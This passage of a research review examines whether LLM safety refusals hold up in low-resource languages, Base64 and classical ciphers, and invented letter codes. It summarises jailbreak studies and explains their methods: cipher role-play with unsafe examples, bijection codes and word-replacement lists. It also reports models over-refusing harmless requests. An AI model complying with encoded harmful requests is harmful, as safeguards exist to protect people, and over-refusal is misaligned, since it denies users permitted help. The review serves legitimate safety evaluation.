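| Language | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused | Olmo: harmful answers | Olmo: harmless refused |
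|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Greek | 10.2% | 2.9% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| Amharic | 9.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.8% |

Llama refused almost no harmless requests in English but more than a quarter of them in Dutch, so its low rate of harmful answers in Dutch came with a greater tendency to refuse in general. Olmo gave more harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests in other languages than in English. A general change in how readily a model refuses could produce both patterns, even if the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests equally well in every language. The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences between languages either, since Llama's rate of harmful answers in Japanese, a high-resource language,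 was close to its rate in Yoruba.

A second test used 500 requests from another collection, WildGuardMix, in 44 languages. Olmo's rate of harmful answers again rose in translation, from 2.8% to 10.7%, and Llama's again fell slightly, from 6.7% to 5.6%. Gemma's rate, which had fallen in translation on HarmBench, rose from 0.8% to 3.2%. Qwen still gave almost no harmful answers but refused 17.0% of the harmless requests, so its good balance on the first test doesn't hold for every kind of request.

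Most models gave fewer harmful answers to localized requests than to translated ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because local names fitted only about a quarter of the templates and the generator could rephrase the text around them. In a smaller run with Apertus-8B and Olmo, Neuwinger and colleagues kept the template wording fixed and changed only the fillings. The rates of harmful answers were then nearly the same, but the requests that succeeded were often different. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of filling, about 45% occurred only with local names, so a test set made by translating English requests would miss them.

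Each request had about 870 translated variants, so even a failure rate below 1% can produce many harmful answers. Qwen gave a harmful answer to at least one variant of 42.5% of the 200 requests. If every attempt had carried the same 0.4% risk, that figure would have been above 90%, so Qwen's failures cluster on certain requests.

All these rates depend on an automated judge that was stricter than two others on a subsample of 5,000 replies, mainly because it also counted partial answers as harmful. For the small Apertus and Llama models in that subsample, the rate rose from English to translation in three cases under the main judge. It also rose in all three under one of the other judges, and in two of them under the other.

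### Frontier models

Large commercial models appear to have closed most of the gap that the 2023 studies found. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test by Deng and colleagues on 13 newer models. Overall, 24.5% of replies were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was within half a percentage point of zero for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper's text puts all of Google's frontier models within one point. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

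The pooled figure may understate the gap on plain requests because it may include replies to jailbreak prompts. The total of 81,900 replies is exactly twice the product of 13 models, 10 languages and 315 requests, which would fit a rerun of both conditions in the original study. Deng and colleagues sent each request alone and then with an English jailbreak prompt attached, and with the jailbreak prompt they found no clear trend with the amount of training data. The high unsafe rates, over 20% even in high-resource languages, also suggest that the pooled figure includes jailbreak prompts.

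In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues found that switching languages can also make a model more cautious. They gave 14 models 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean, and the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on average on a 100-point risk scale. However, Korean is not a low-resource language, and the adversarial wording had been developed largely in English. When the researchers made the requests without that wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models were less safe. Part of the caution therefore came from jailbreak prompts working less well in Korean.

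*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, is less reassuring. It reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. This does not directly contradict Lee and colleagues, who counted unsafe answers, because a model that stops refusing may give a useless answer instead of an unsafe one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which gave human labels precedence over a judge's, found that safeguards in other languages were only slightly weaker than in English, with the weakest results for protection against jailbreaks.

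Poor translation can also make a model look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a request into a low-resource language is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of the commercial models tested. In longer conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu, however, human translators obtained more harmful answers than automatic translation did. The paper attributes the lower rate under automatic translation to poor translation rather than stronger safeguards. The human translators may also have adapted the conversations as they went, so the effect of translation alone is uncertain.

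System cards, the reports developers publish on testing new models, are another possible source of such results. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to single-turn harmful requests, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of recent models. Overall results like these can hide failures in rare languages. If Yoruba made up 1% of the test prompts, even a total failure in Yoruba would lower the average by at most one percentage point.

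### Misreading, missed harm and missing refusal

When a model does not refuse a harmful request in a rare language, it may have misinterpreted the request, not detected the harm, or detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers have so far only partly separated these causes.

| Study | How it sorts replies | Misreading | Missed harm or missing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Harmful, refused, unclear | Partly separate, within "unclear" | Not separated |
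| Deng and colleagues | Unsafe, safe, invalid | Partly separate, within "invalid" | Not separated |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Harmful or not; harmless requests refused or not | Counts as safe, like a refusal | Not separated |
| Aziz and colleagues | Refused or not, plus the model's activations | Counts as a non-refusal | Partly separated |

Some of GPT-4's unclear replies in 2023 were plain misreadings. In one, the model took a request for a computer script to be about a theatre play. In other unclear replies, it named the language, translated the request into English and stopped, or repeated phrases until the text became incoherent. GPT-4 must have read the requests it translated, so the "unclear" category also includes requests it read successfully. Yong and colleagues did not investigate how much of the category came from mistranslation and how much from GPT-4's weak command of the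 language, and they say their study shows how the attack works but not why.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) identifies the same confusion in later benchmarks that ask for free-text answers, where basic grammar errors can be mistaken for a safety result. The paper instead compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write in the language, though it still has to read it.

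Aziz and colleagues studied the internals of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so on average their refusals still depended on content. The gap between the two rates varied widely by model and language. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones, a gap of about 85 percentage points. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a gap of about 4 points. In Amharic, it refused about 5% of both.

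Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models' activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. They computed the direction from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones in ten high-resource languages, then scored each new request by how far its activations lay along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one, and the weakest results were still far above the 50% expected from guessing. This was true in several cases where the model rarely refused, so a complete absence of any harm signal cannot explain many of the failures.

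The signal tended to be weaker in low-resource languages, though. Harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so they reached the range associated with refusal less often. This makes it hard to tell whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. A researcher can get a good classifier for Swahili by lowering the threshold, so in that sense the model has the information, but the part of the network that produces refusals may need a stronger signal than it gets. It is also unclear what the signal consists of, since a single recognised word could raise the score even if the model missed the rest of the sentence. The test's 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts cannot all be one-to-one pairs, so differences in subject or style may also have helped to separate them.

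It is also hard to rule out that these models misread the requests. They scored between 23% and 35% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba on a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives 25%. But an exam question is harder than a short request, and Gemma separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in Swahili despite scoring 29% on the exam. Qwen scored 26% in Amharic and had a harm gap of about zero. Aziz and colleagues recorded only whether each reply was a refusal, so their figures don't show how many of Qwen's non-refusals in Amharic contained anything harmful. Running a decoding check in each language and sorting the replies by harm as well as refusal would settle much of this uncertainty.

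### From rare languages to codes with no training text

Models can understand harmful requests in some natural languages without reliably refusing them, even when the prompt contains no trick. GPT-4 could answer harmful requests in Zulu in 2023, and Olmo could do so in Greek in 2026, although both refused nearly all of them in English. Mismatched generalization predicts this gap. Because Olmo's training data are public, researchers could check the explanation by counting the safety examples in each language.

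Successful refusals in low-resource languages are harder to generalise to codes, because a model that refuses in Yoruba may have had safety training in Yoruba or a neighbouring language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that additional training on many languages also helps in languages left out of that training. Even a low-resource language shares names, numerals and loanwords with better-documented ones and appears in many contexts in the pretraining data, while an invented alphabet may have no such support.

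The trend in refusal from high-resource to low-resource languages cannot be reliably extended to zero training text, as Olmo's results show. Olmo gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time in French and 24.4% in Greek, but only 7.8% in Amharic, perhaps because it understood less. A model could not read a language with no training text at all. A prompt-defined code also has no training text, but a capable model may read it well because it comes with a key.

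Models can also treat codes as suspicious, which they mostly don't do with rare languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 6% of harmless requests across the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, but it refused nearly all harmless requests written in look-alike letters. Testing a model in a rare language is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will over-refuse in a code.

A model might refuse harmful requests more reliably in English written in an invented alphabet than in Yoruba. If each symbol stands for one letter, the model can recover the exact English sentence, including its familiar wording, whereas a Yoruba sentence has its own words and grammar.

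## Ciphers that models already know from pretraining

Base64, Morse code and the Caesar shift are an intermediate case between rare languages and invented alphabets. A model's pretraining data usually includes web pages that use or explain them, so the model doesn't need a key in the prompt. But its training data probably contains few examples of a harmful request in one of these codes followed by a refusal.

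Base64 hides the wording more thoroughly than Morse code or a Caesar shift of a fixed size, which always write a given word the same way. It treats text as a string of bits, cuts the string into groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. For example, "how do I water a fern" becomes "aG93IGRvIEkgd2F0ZXIgYSBmZXJu". Every three characters of this text become four, so the encoded form of a word depends on where in the text the word starts. The encoding of "fern" on its own begins with "ZmVy", which appears nowhere in the encoded sentence.

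Some safety data is now written in these codes. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that lists Base64 among its risks, with one risky and one harmless example. Developers of chat models may well have done something similar. The early experiments are also on the web, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. A refusal in Base64 by a 2023 model is therefore better evidence that refusal carried over than the same refusal by a 2026 model.

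### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. They also tested encoding only the request or only the answer, and ran the same tests on Claude v1.3. They labelled all replies by hand.

| Condition (32 requests) | GPT-4: harmful / refused | Claude v1.3: harmful / refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in plaintext | 3% / 94% | 0% / 100% |
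| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% / 94% | 3% / 94% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% / 88% | 0% / 97% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% / 66% | 38% / 56% |

When the models could answer in English, refusal mostly carried over. Claude refused 31 of the 32 encoded requests and GPT-4 refused 28. Both also answered a harmless riddle in Base64, so they were not refusing everything in that encoding, although one riddle is weak evidence. These results are somewhat at odds with using Base64 as the main example of mismatched generalization. If safety training did not cover encoded requests, encoding alone should have caused many failures.

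Wei and colleagues describe the encoded request as more important than the encoded answer. The table doesn't really support this, since encoding only the request and encoding only the answer gave results that differ by one request for each model, in opposite directions. Only encoding both had a large effect. Their explanation is that the text a model has already decoded and written steers it towards refusing. In one printed reply, GPT-4 first wrote the request out in English and then declined it. A model that has to answer in Base64 does not produce that familiar English text, and it has to begin any refusal with characters that refusal training may never have covered. This would suggest that refusal in 2023 depended partly on wording, though the experiment cannot rule out that reading and writing a code at the same time left the model less able to judge the request.

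The researchers also sent the Base64 text with no instructions, not even the usual notice that the text is encoded. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 5 requests, compared with 1 in plaintext, and Claude gave 1, compared with 0. With ROT13, a Caesar shift of 13 places, most replies were unclear (62% for GPT-4 and 91% for Claude). In one such reply, GPT-4 misread a single word and recommended font websites.

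### CipherChat and the role-play without a cipher

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test called CipherChat, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. They took 199 requests in each of 11 safety domains from a Chinese benchmark, translated them into English, and tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in both languages. The prompt cast the model as an expert in the cipher, explained the cipher, and included three sample exchanges written in the cipher with unsafe replies.

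Yuan and colleagues call a reply valid if it is natural and relevant, and annotators first checked 50 replies per cipher for this. The last column gives the rate of unsafe replies to crime-related requests where there were enough valid replies to report one.

| Code | Valid replies: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Unsafe replies: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, Atbash | 0% / 24% | not reported |
| English, Morse | 0% / 86% | not reported / 55.3% |
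| English, Caesar | 0% / 94% | not reported / 73.4% |
| English, ASCII codes | 48% / 100% | 37.2% / 68.3% |
| Chinese, GBK codes | 0% / 0% | not reported |
| Chinese, ASCII codes | 6% / 6% | not reported |
| Chinese, UTF codes | 52% / 98% | 39.2% / 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode codes | 72% / 98% | 26.6% / 10.7% |

ASCII, GBK, UTF and Unicode are standards for representing characters as numbers. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to the plaintext requests. GPT-4 could use more of the codes than GPT-3.5 and usually gave more unsafe replies, as mismatched generalization predicts. An exception was Chinese in Unicode, which GPT-4 handled better than GPT-3.5 while giving fewer unsafe replies.

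Across all 11 domains, GPT-4's average was 72.1% for English in ASCII and 45.2% for Chinese in Unicode. The rates were close to 100% for unfairness, insults and mental health. The crime-related requests test refusal better than these averages do, because many of the requests in the full set are not ones that a model should refuse. For example, one question in the physical-harm domain is whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight. GPT-4 normally answers it, and under CipherChat it answered with a sneer, which copies the tone of the unsafe samples but is not a failure to refuse.

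The result that fits the study's main claim least well comes from a version with no cipher. Yuan and colleagues kept the role-play about communicating in a cipher but wrote the samples, the request and the reply in ordinary English. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the crime-related requests, about as many as with the real ciphers. When the role-play named English instead of a cipher, the rate fell to 1.0%. Describing the conversation as being in code was therefore enough to lower refusal, without any encoding. In the template control in Zhang and colleagues' study, such an announcement instead raised refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

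The ciphers did have some effect. In one test the researchers removed the role-play, and in another they replaced the unsafe samples with harmless ones. These are the rates at which GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to the English crime-related requests.

| What the prompt contained | No cipher | Morse | Caesar | ASCII codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and unsafe samples | 70.9% | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
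| Unsafe samples only | 1.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| Role-play and harmless samples | 1.0% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |

When the prompt included three unsafe samples but no role-play, GPT-4 almost never gave unsafe replies in plain English, but it did so more than half the time in a cipher. So encoding had its own effect in English, at least when something else in the prompt also encouraged an unsafe reply. In Chinese, the role-play accounts for nearly all the unsafe replies, because the unsafe rates without it were 2.5% in UTF and zero in Unicode. The bottom row shows that the unsafe samples were essential in ASCII but not in Morse or Caesar.

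No condition in the study removes both the role-play and the unsafe samples from a coded prompt. Wei and colleagues came closest when they sent Base64 text without instructions, and the effect was small.

Claude 2, by contrast, gave no unsafe replies to the crime-related requests in ASCII codes, despite the same role-play and samples, and 96% of its replies were valid. Yuan and colleagues count a sensible refusal as valid, so a model from 2023 could evidently communicate in the code and stay safe. It is unclear whether Anthropic had trained the model on similar prompts.

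GPT-4 was also given 100 everyday instructions through the CipherChat prompt. It completed 98% of them in ASCII codes and 84% in the Caesar cipher, so it was not refusing coded text in general. However, these instructions aren't matched to the harmful ones by subject, so they can't be used to measure a proper harm gap.

### What decoding accuracy reveals about recognised harm

The 2023 studies asked models to act on coded requests, but Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode them. They tested five models from 2024 on 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful instructions in each of nine ciphers. The prompt contained one worked example of every cipher but did not identify the one in use.

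Caesar, Atbash and Morse were the only three of the nine ciphers that any model could read to a useful degree. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 on all three. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on Caesar and 0.94 on Morse but 0.39 on Atbash, and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.34 and 0.66. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could barely decode anything. No model scored above 0.12 on the other six ciphers.

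Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only what occurs in their pretraining data, but their choice of ciphers makes this hard to establish. Two of the six failures were RSA and AES, modern encryption methods that a model can't be expected to break by reading, and another two needed a secret keyword that the prompt did not supply. Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a series of As and Bs, is a fairer test because it is simple and has no key. But it makes a text almost eight times longer in tokens, so its rarity may not be the reason for the failure.

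Comparing how well a model decodes harmless and harmful text is more informative, because a Caesar cipher scrambles both in the same way and the model cannot tell them apart from the surface. If it decodes harmless text well but declines to decode harmful text, it must have internally decoded enough of the message to detect the harm. A drop in accuracy on harmful text is therefore a possible sign that the model recognized the harm through the cipher.

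It could also mean that the harmful texts were harder to decode. The BLEU scores used here help to separate the two explanations because they measure partial overlap in word sequences. A refusal shares almost no words with the original, while a decoding with one wrong word shares most of them.

| Model and cipher | Exact match: harmless / harmful | Partial overlap: harmless / harmful |
|---|---|---|
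| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar | 0.99 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 0.90 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average | 0.71 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, Morse | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, average | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.54 |

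The averages include Bacon's cipher, which neither model could decode. Without it, Claude's exact matches fall from 0.95 to 0.61.

Claude's two scores fall together in both Morse and Caesar, which points to refusal, whereas its Atbash losses look mostly like small errors. GPT-4o shows hardly any sign of refusing. Its Morse score did not change, and its Caesar losses come mostly from answers that were nearly correct. Its average drop of 0.06 therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it weakly recognizes harm.

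In another test, GPT-4o had to check its own decoded text and withhold anything harmful. Its exact-match rate on harmful instructions in the Caesar cipher fell from 0.76 to 0.10, while its rate on harmless text was still 0.94. GPT-4o could evidently recognize the harm when asked to check the English text, but it is unknown whether it had already detected the harm while decoding. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, made almost no difference when it checked only the encoded input, but it blocked most of the same instructions when it could also see the decoded output.

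### Whether a model should refuse to decode

Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to decode a message as over-refusal. The user has asked what the message says, and decoding a harmful question does not answer it. A moderator or a worried parent may have good reasons to want the message decoded, and free tools can undo a Caesar shift. On this view, the better behaviour is to decode the instruction, note that it is harmful, and refuse to carry it out.

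That argument is weaker when the coded text is itself a harmful answer. Maskey and colleagues found that Claude decoded the openings of harmful answers more often than it decoded harmful instructions. In the Caesar cipher, the exact-match rates were 0.78 for the openings and 0.64 for the instructions. They would prefer the reverse, but the openings were short and probably revealed little, so decoding them may have been reasonable.

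A model's refusal to decode a message, even if unhelpful, is evidence that refusal can carry over to ciphers, perhaps too broadly. But a model that decodes a harmful instruction on request may still decline to act on it, so decoding alone doesn't show that refusal fails to carry over.

### Later models

Handa and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to four models from 2024, with an added sentence that encouraged the model to comply. The plaintext column comes from the same requests with the same kind of added sentence.

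| Model | Plaintext: harmful | Base64: decoded / harmful | ROT13: decoded / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% / 10% | 98% / 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 86% / 46% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 6% |

GPT-4o decoded nearly all the requests and refused or otherwise avoided harm in most cases, though less reliably than in plaintext. Handa and colleagues suspect that developers had by then added common ciphers to safety training. That could explain GPT-4o's results, but Gemini's rate of harmful replies in Base64 was almost six times its plaintext rate. Llama-3.1-70B's rate in Base64 was 44%, but this was no higher than its plaintext rate, so reporting the 44% alone would wrongly suggest that the encoding caused it. The judge also rated 28% of Llama's replies to ROT13 as harmful, although the model had fully decoded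 none of the requests. This suggests that the model partly decoded some requests or that the judge made many errors.

Tests of these ciphers on models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. None of the four small models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 could read Base64, so there is no Base64 equivalent of the harm gap they measured in other codes.

Even larger models do not always know these ciphers well. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models failed to write legible ROT13, even for a question about the capital of Hawaii, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded.

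Evidence about more capable models is limited. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning seemed to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet safer against a single cipher but not against harder combinations. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) used scrambled alphabets, and some models wrote their refusals in the code. Those models could therefore refuse without switching back to English, the point at which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 most often failed with Base64 in 2023.

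## Codes defined only in the prompt

GPT-4 could not use made-up ciphers in 2023, but later models can learn some codes from the prompt alone. How well they learn depends on the kind of code and what the prompt contains.

### Learning an unseen language

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) makes unseen languages out of known ones. It takes text in a well-documented language, such as French, and replaces each letter with another according to a fixed random rule. Vowels become other vowels and consonants become other consonants, so the result still looks like words. The text keeps the grammar and word order of French, but its words should be new to any model. Researchers can then reverse the rule on a model's output and score it with existing tools for French.

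The prompt presents the text as a new language with an invented name and doesn't reveal the letter rule. It supplies dictionary entries for the words in the text, three translated examples, notes on word forms and a short description of the grammar. Bafna and colleagues did this for ten languages: German, French, Spanish, Czech, Polish, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Telugu and Vietnamese. Their main tests used GPT-5.1, with two small open models for comparison. The models could not get around the task by undoing the letter rule, even with step-by-step instructions, so the scores reflect how well they used the dictionary and the other notes.

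Without any material about the invented languages in the prompt, the translations had almost nothing to do with the source text. The notes improved translation into English, but translation from English was hardly better than replacing each word with its dictionary entry. Bafna and colleagues had another language model list the errors in each translation and compute a score. One critical error was enough for the worst score. With all the notes in the prompt, 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations from English scored better than that. The researchers also read samples and judged the output unusable in both directions.

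Some of the errors would ruin a refusal test. A Marathi phrase meaning "quickly dispersed" came out as "escalated quickly" because a word was missing from the dictionary. The German for "parasocial relationships" became "paranoid relationships" because the dictionary search returned a similar-looking word. A near-complete dictionary greatly improved reading, by more than 10 points for German on one automatic measure.

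On exam questions and two other tasks, the model did best when it first translated the text into English and then solved the task in English. In a refusal test, translating first would again give the model the familiar English wording before it replied.

Earlier work had tried this with a real language. *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark, reported that a model could translate Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from its training data, with a grammar book in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book made this possible. They separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. They scored its translations by overlap with a reference translation, where higher is better.

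| What the prompt contained | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text, yet for translation into English they did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang the whole book did better, but examples with word-by-word glosses scored nearly as high, at 33.7. The explanations alone helped somewhat, perhaps partly because they mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use grammatical explanations effectively for translation. An experimenter who wants a model to learn a code should therefore include worked examples as well as the rules.

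### Learning a code from examples

A model can perform well in a code without having learned it, because it can guess a lot from whatever it can still read. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *ICL CIPHERS*. They replaced part of the vocabulary in short texts, such as product reviews, with unrelated words and word fragments. In one version, each item always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the code. In the other, the replacement was chosen at random each time, so there was no code to learn. The prompt contained 20 examples with correct answers but no key.

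Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took four tests each. They scored higher with the consistent code in 13 of the 16 cases, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent code and 64.7% under the random one. On this task the difference grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 points with fifty. So the models learned something about the code, but most of their accuracy didn't depend on it. Gemma 2 sorted 80.8% of the reviews correctly even when the replacements were random.

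Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also relied on guessing. Both were much worse at decoding random strings of letters than ordinary sentences in the same ciphers. The two models decoded 44.69% of the test sentences in common ciphers and 16.25% in codes the researchers invented. Guessing is a problem for refusal tests because a model that fills gaps with likely words may turn an unusual request into a more ordinary one and answer that instead.

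### How many codes there are

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) is the largest study of refusal in prompt-defined codes. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from the letters of the alphabet to letters or numbers. Huang and colleagues control the difficulty of a code mainly through its dispersion, the number of letters that do not stand for themselves. Dispersion ranges from 0, which leaves the text in ordinary English, to 26, which changes every letter.

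For letter-to-letter codes, the number of codes with dispersion d in an alphabet of n letters is

C(n, d) × D(d)

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose the d letters that change, and D(d) is the number of ways to rearrange them so that none stays in place. Mathematicians call such rearrangements derangements. D(0) is 1, D(1) is 0, and after that D(d) = (d − 1) × [D(d − 1) + D(d − 2)]. With an alphabet that contains only f, e, r and n, the counts are as follows.

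| Dispersion d | C(4, d) | D(d) | Number of codes | One way to write "fern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | nerf |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | erfn |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 | efnr |

No code has dispersion 1, because a letter that changes must take another letter's place, and that letter then has to change too. The counts add up to 24, the number of ways to order four letters.

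With 26 letters, there are 325 codes of dispersion 2 and 5,200 of dispersion 3, few enough for a developer to include them all in safety training. But there are about 4 × 10²⁶ codes in total, and roughly 37% of them change every letter. Even if one token were enough to cover a code, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would cover only about one code in 70 trillion. Refusal in a randomly drawn code must therefore come from generalization.

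### Refusal as the code gets harder

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and presented their results at ICLR 2025. Each prompt explained a randomly drawn code, gave ten examples of translation into it, and ended with a harmful request in the code. The researchers decoded the replies, then used GPT-4o-mini to correct small spelling errors and flag harmful answers. People removed the false positives, keeping only answers that were specific, correct and of practical use, which is a stricter standard than in most attack studies.

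The models could evidently work with these codes, although the models in *RASHID* could not undo a letter rule. This may be because the tasks differed. Huang and colleagues encoded English text, and many of their codes left part of the alphabet unchanged.

To see how a code's difficulty affects the response, Huang and colleagues gave 35 requests to Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini in codes of increasing dispersion, with six random codes for each request. They sorted the failed attempts into standard refusals, incoherent text and unhelpful replies, which mostly repeated the request and asked how to help.

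When the code changed only a few letters, the models wrote coherently and often refused. When it changed a moderate number, they still wrote coherently but refused less, and harmful answers peaked. When it changed more, the models began to repeat single words or phrases, and both harmful answers and refusals fell to zero. The absence of refusals is weak evidence about safety training, because a model that can no longer write in the code cannot write a recognisable refusal in it, and the count included only refusals with a standard opening.

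The codes also made the models worse at ordinary questions. Huang and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and gave them ten further examples of exam questions answered in the code. Accuracy fell steadily as the code changed more letters or replaced each letter with a longer string of symbols.

The researchers then plotted the rate of harmful answers against exam accuracy for codes of different difficulty. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the rate first rose as the codes got easier, because the answers became more coherent, and then fell, because the models refused more. The more capable model in a family had a higher peak, at a higher exam score. In Gemini models, however, the rate kept rising as the codes got easier.

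Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their results on the full set of 320 requests are less clear.

| Model | Requests with at least one harmful answer | Codes tried per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 |

Opus scored below Haiku, a smaller model of the same generation, and GPT-4o scored below GPT-4o-mini despite a few more attempts. Both differences could be due to chance. On a second set of 50 requests, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 88% and GPT-4o to 66%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues say that the version of GPT-4o they used had stronger safety training than an earlier release. Capability and safety training change together between commercial models, so such comparisons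 can't isolate the effect of capability.

The percentages also count a request as a success if any of the codes worked. Repeated attempts more than doubled the single-attempt rate on every model, so one random code got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fewer than 44% of requests. Repetition doesn't fully explain the results, because six random codes together got harmful answers from this model on 73.8% of requests, while eleven older encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, together got them on 20.9%. Part of that difference may come from the worked examples in the prompt, or from the model's difficulty reading some of the older encodings.

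### Overload or mismatched generalization

Huang and colleagues explain their results with a computational overload hypothesis. To reply in a new code, a model has to translate in both directions, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful. If translation uses much of the available computation, less is left for answering and judging harm. Huang and colleagues contrast this with mismatched generalization, where the cause is a gap in safety training.

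Under both hypotheses, harmful answers should peak at moderate difficulty. As more letters change, the translation gets harder and the text looks less like anything in the safety data. Either change could reduce refusals, and in both cases harmful answers disappear once the model can no longer use the code. The drop in exam accuracy doesn't show which hypothesis is right either, because a model that misreads a question will get it wrong however much capacity it has left for thinking about the answer.

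In the same study, Huang and colleagues added a second model to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs, with instructions to detect unsafe content in the coded conversation. When the filter was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate of harmful answers fell by only 10 percentage points. As a filter, Sonnet did not have to compose an answer or write in the code. If the main problem were too many tasks at once, removing most of them should have helped more. But the filter still had to decode the text, and it may not have done so thoroughly when its instructions were only to look for unsafe content.

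Easy codes are also a problem for the overload hypothesis. One code that Handa and colleagues invented replaces whole words according to a list in the prompt. GPT-4o decoded 98% of the requests in this code, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% in plaintext to 40%. Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 92%, and its rate rose from 8% to 66%. Decoding was evidently easy, and the list even contained the original English words, but the models refused much less often. This fits mismatched generalization better. The instructions could also explain it, since following a list of replacements gives the model another aim that competes with refusing.

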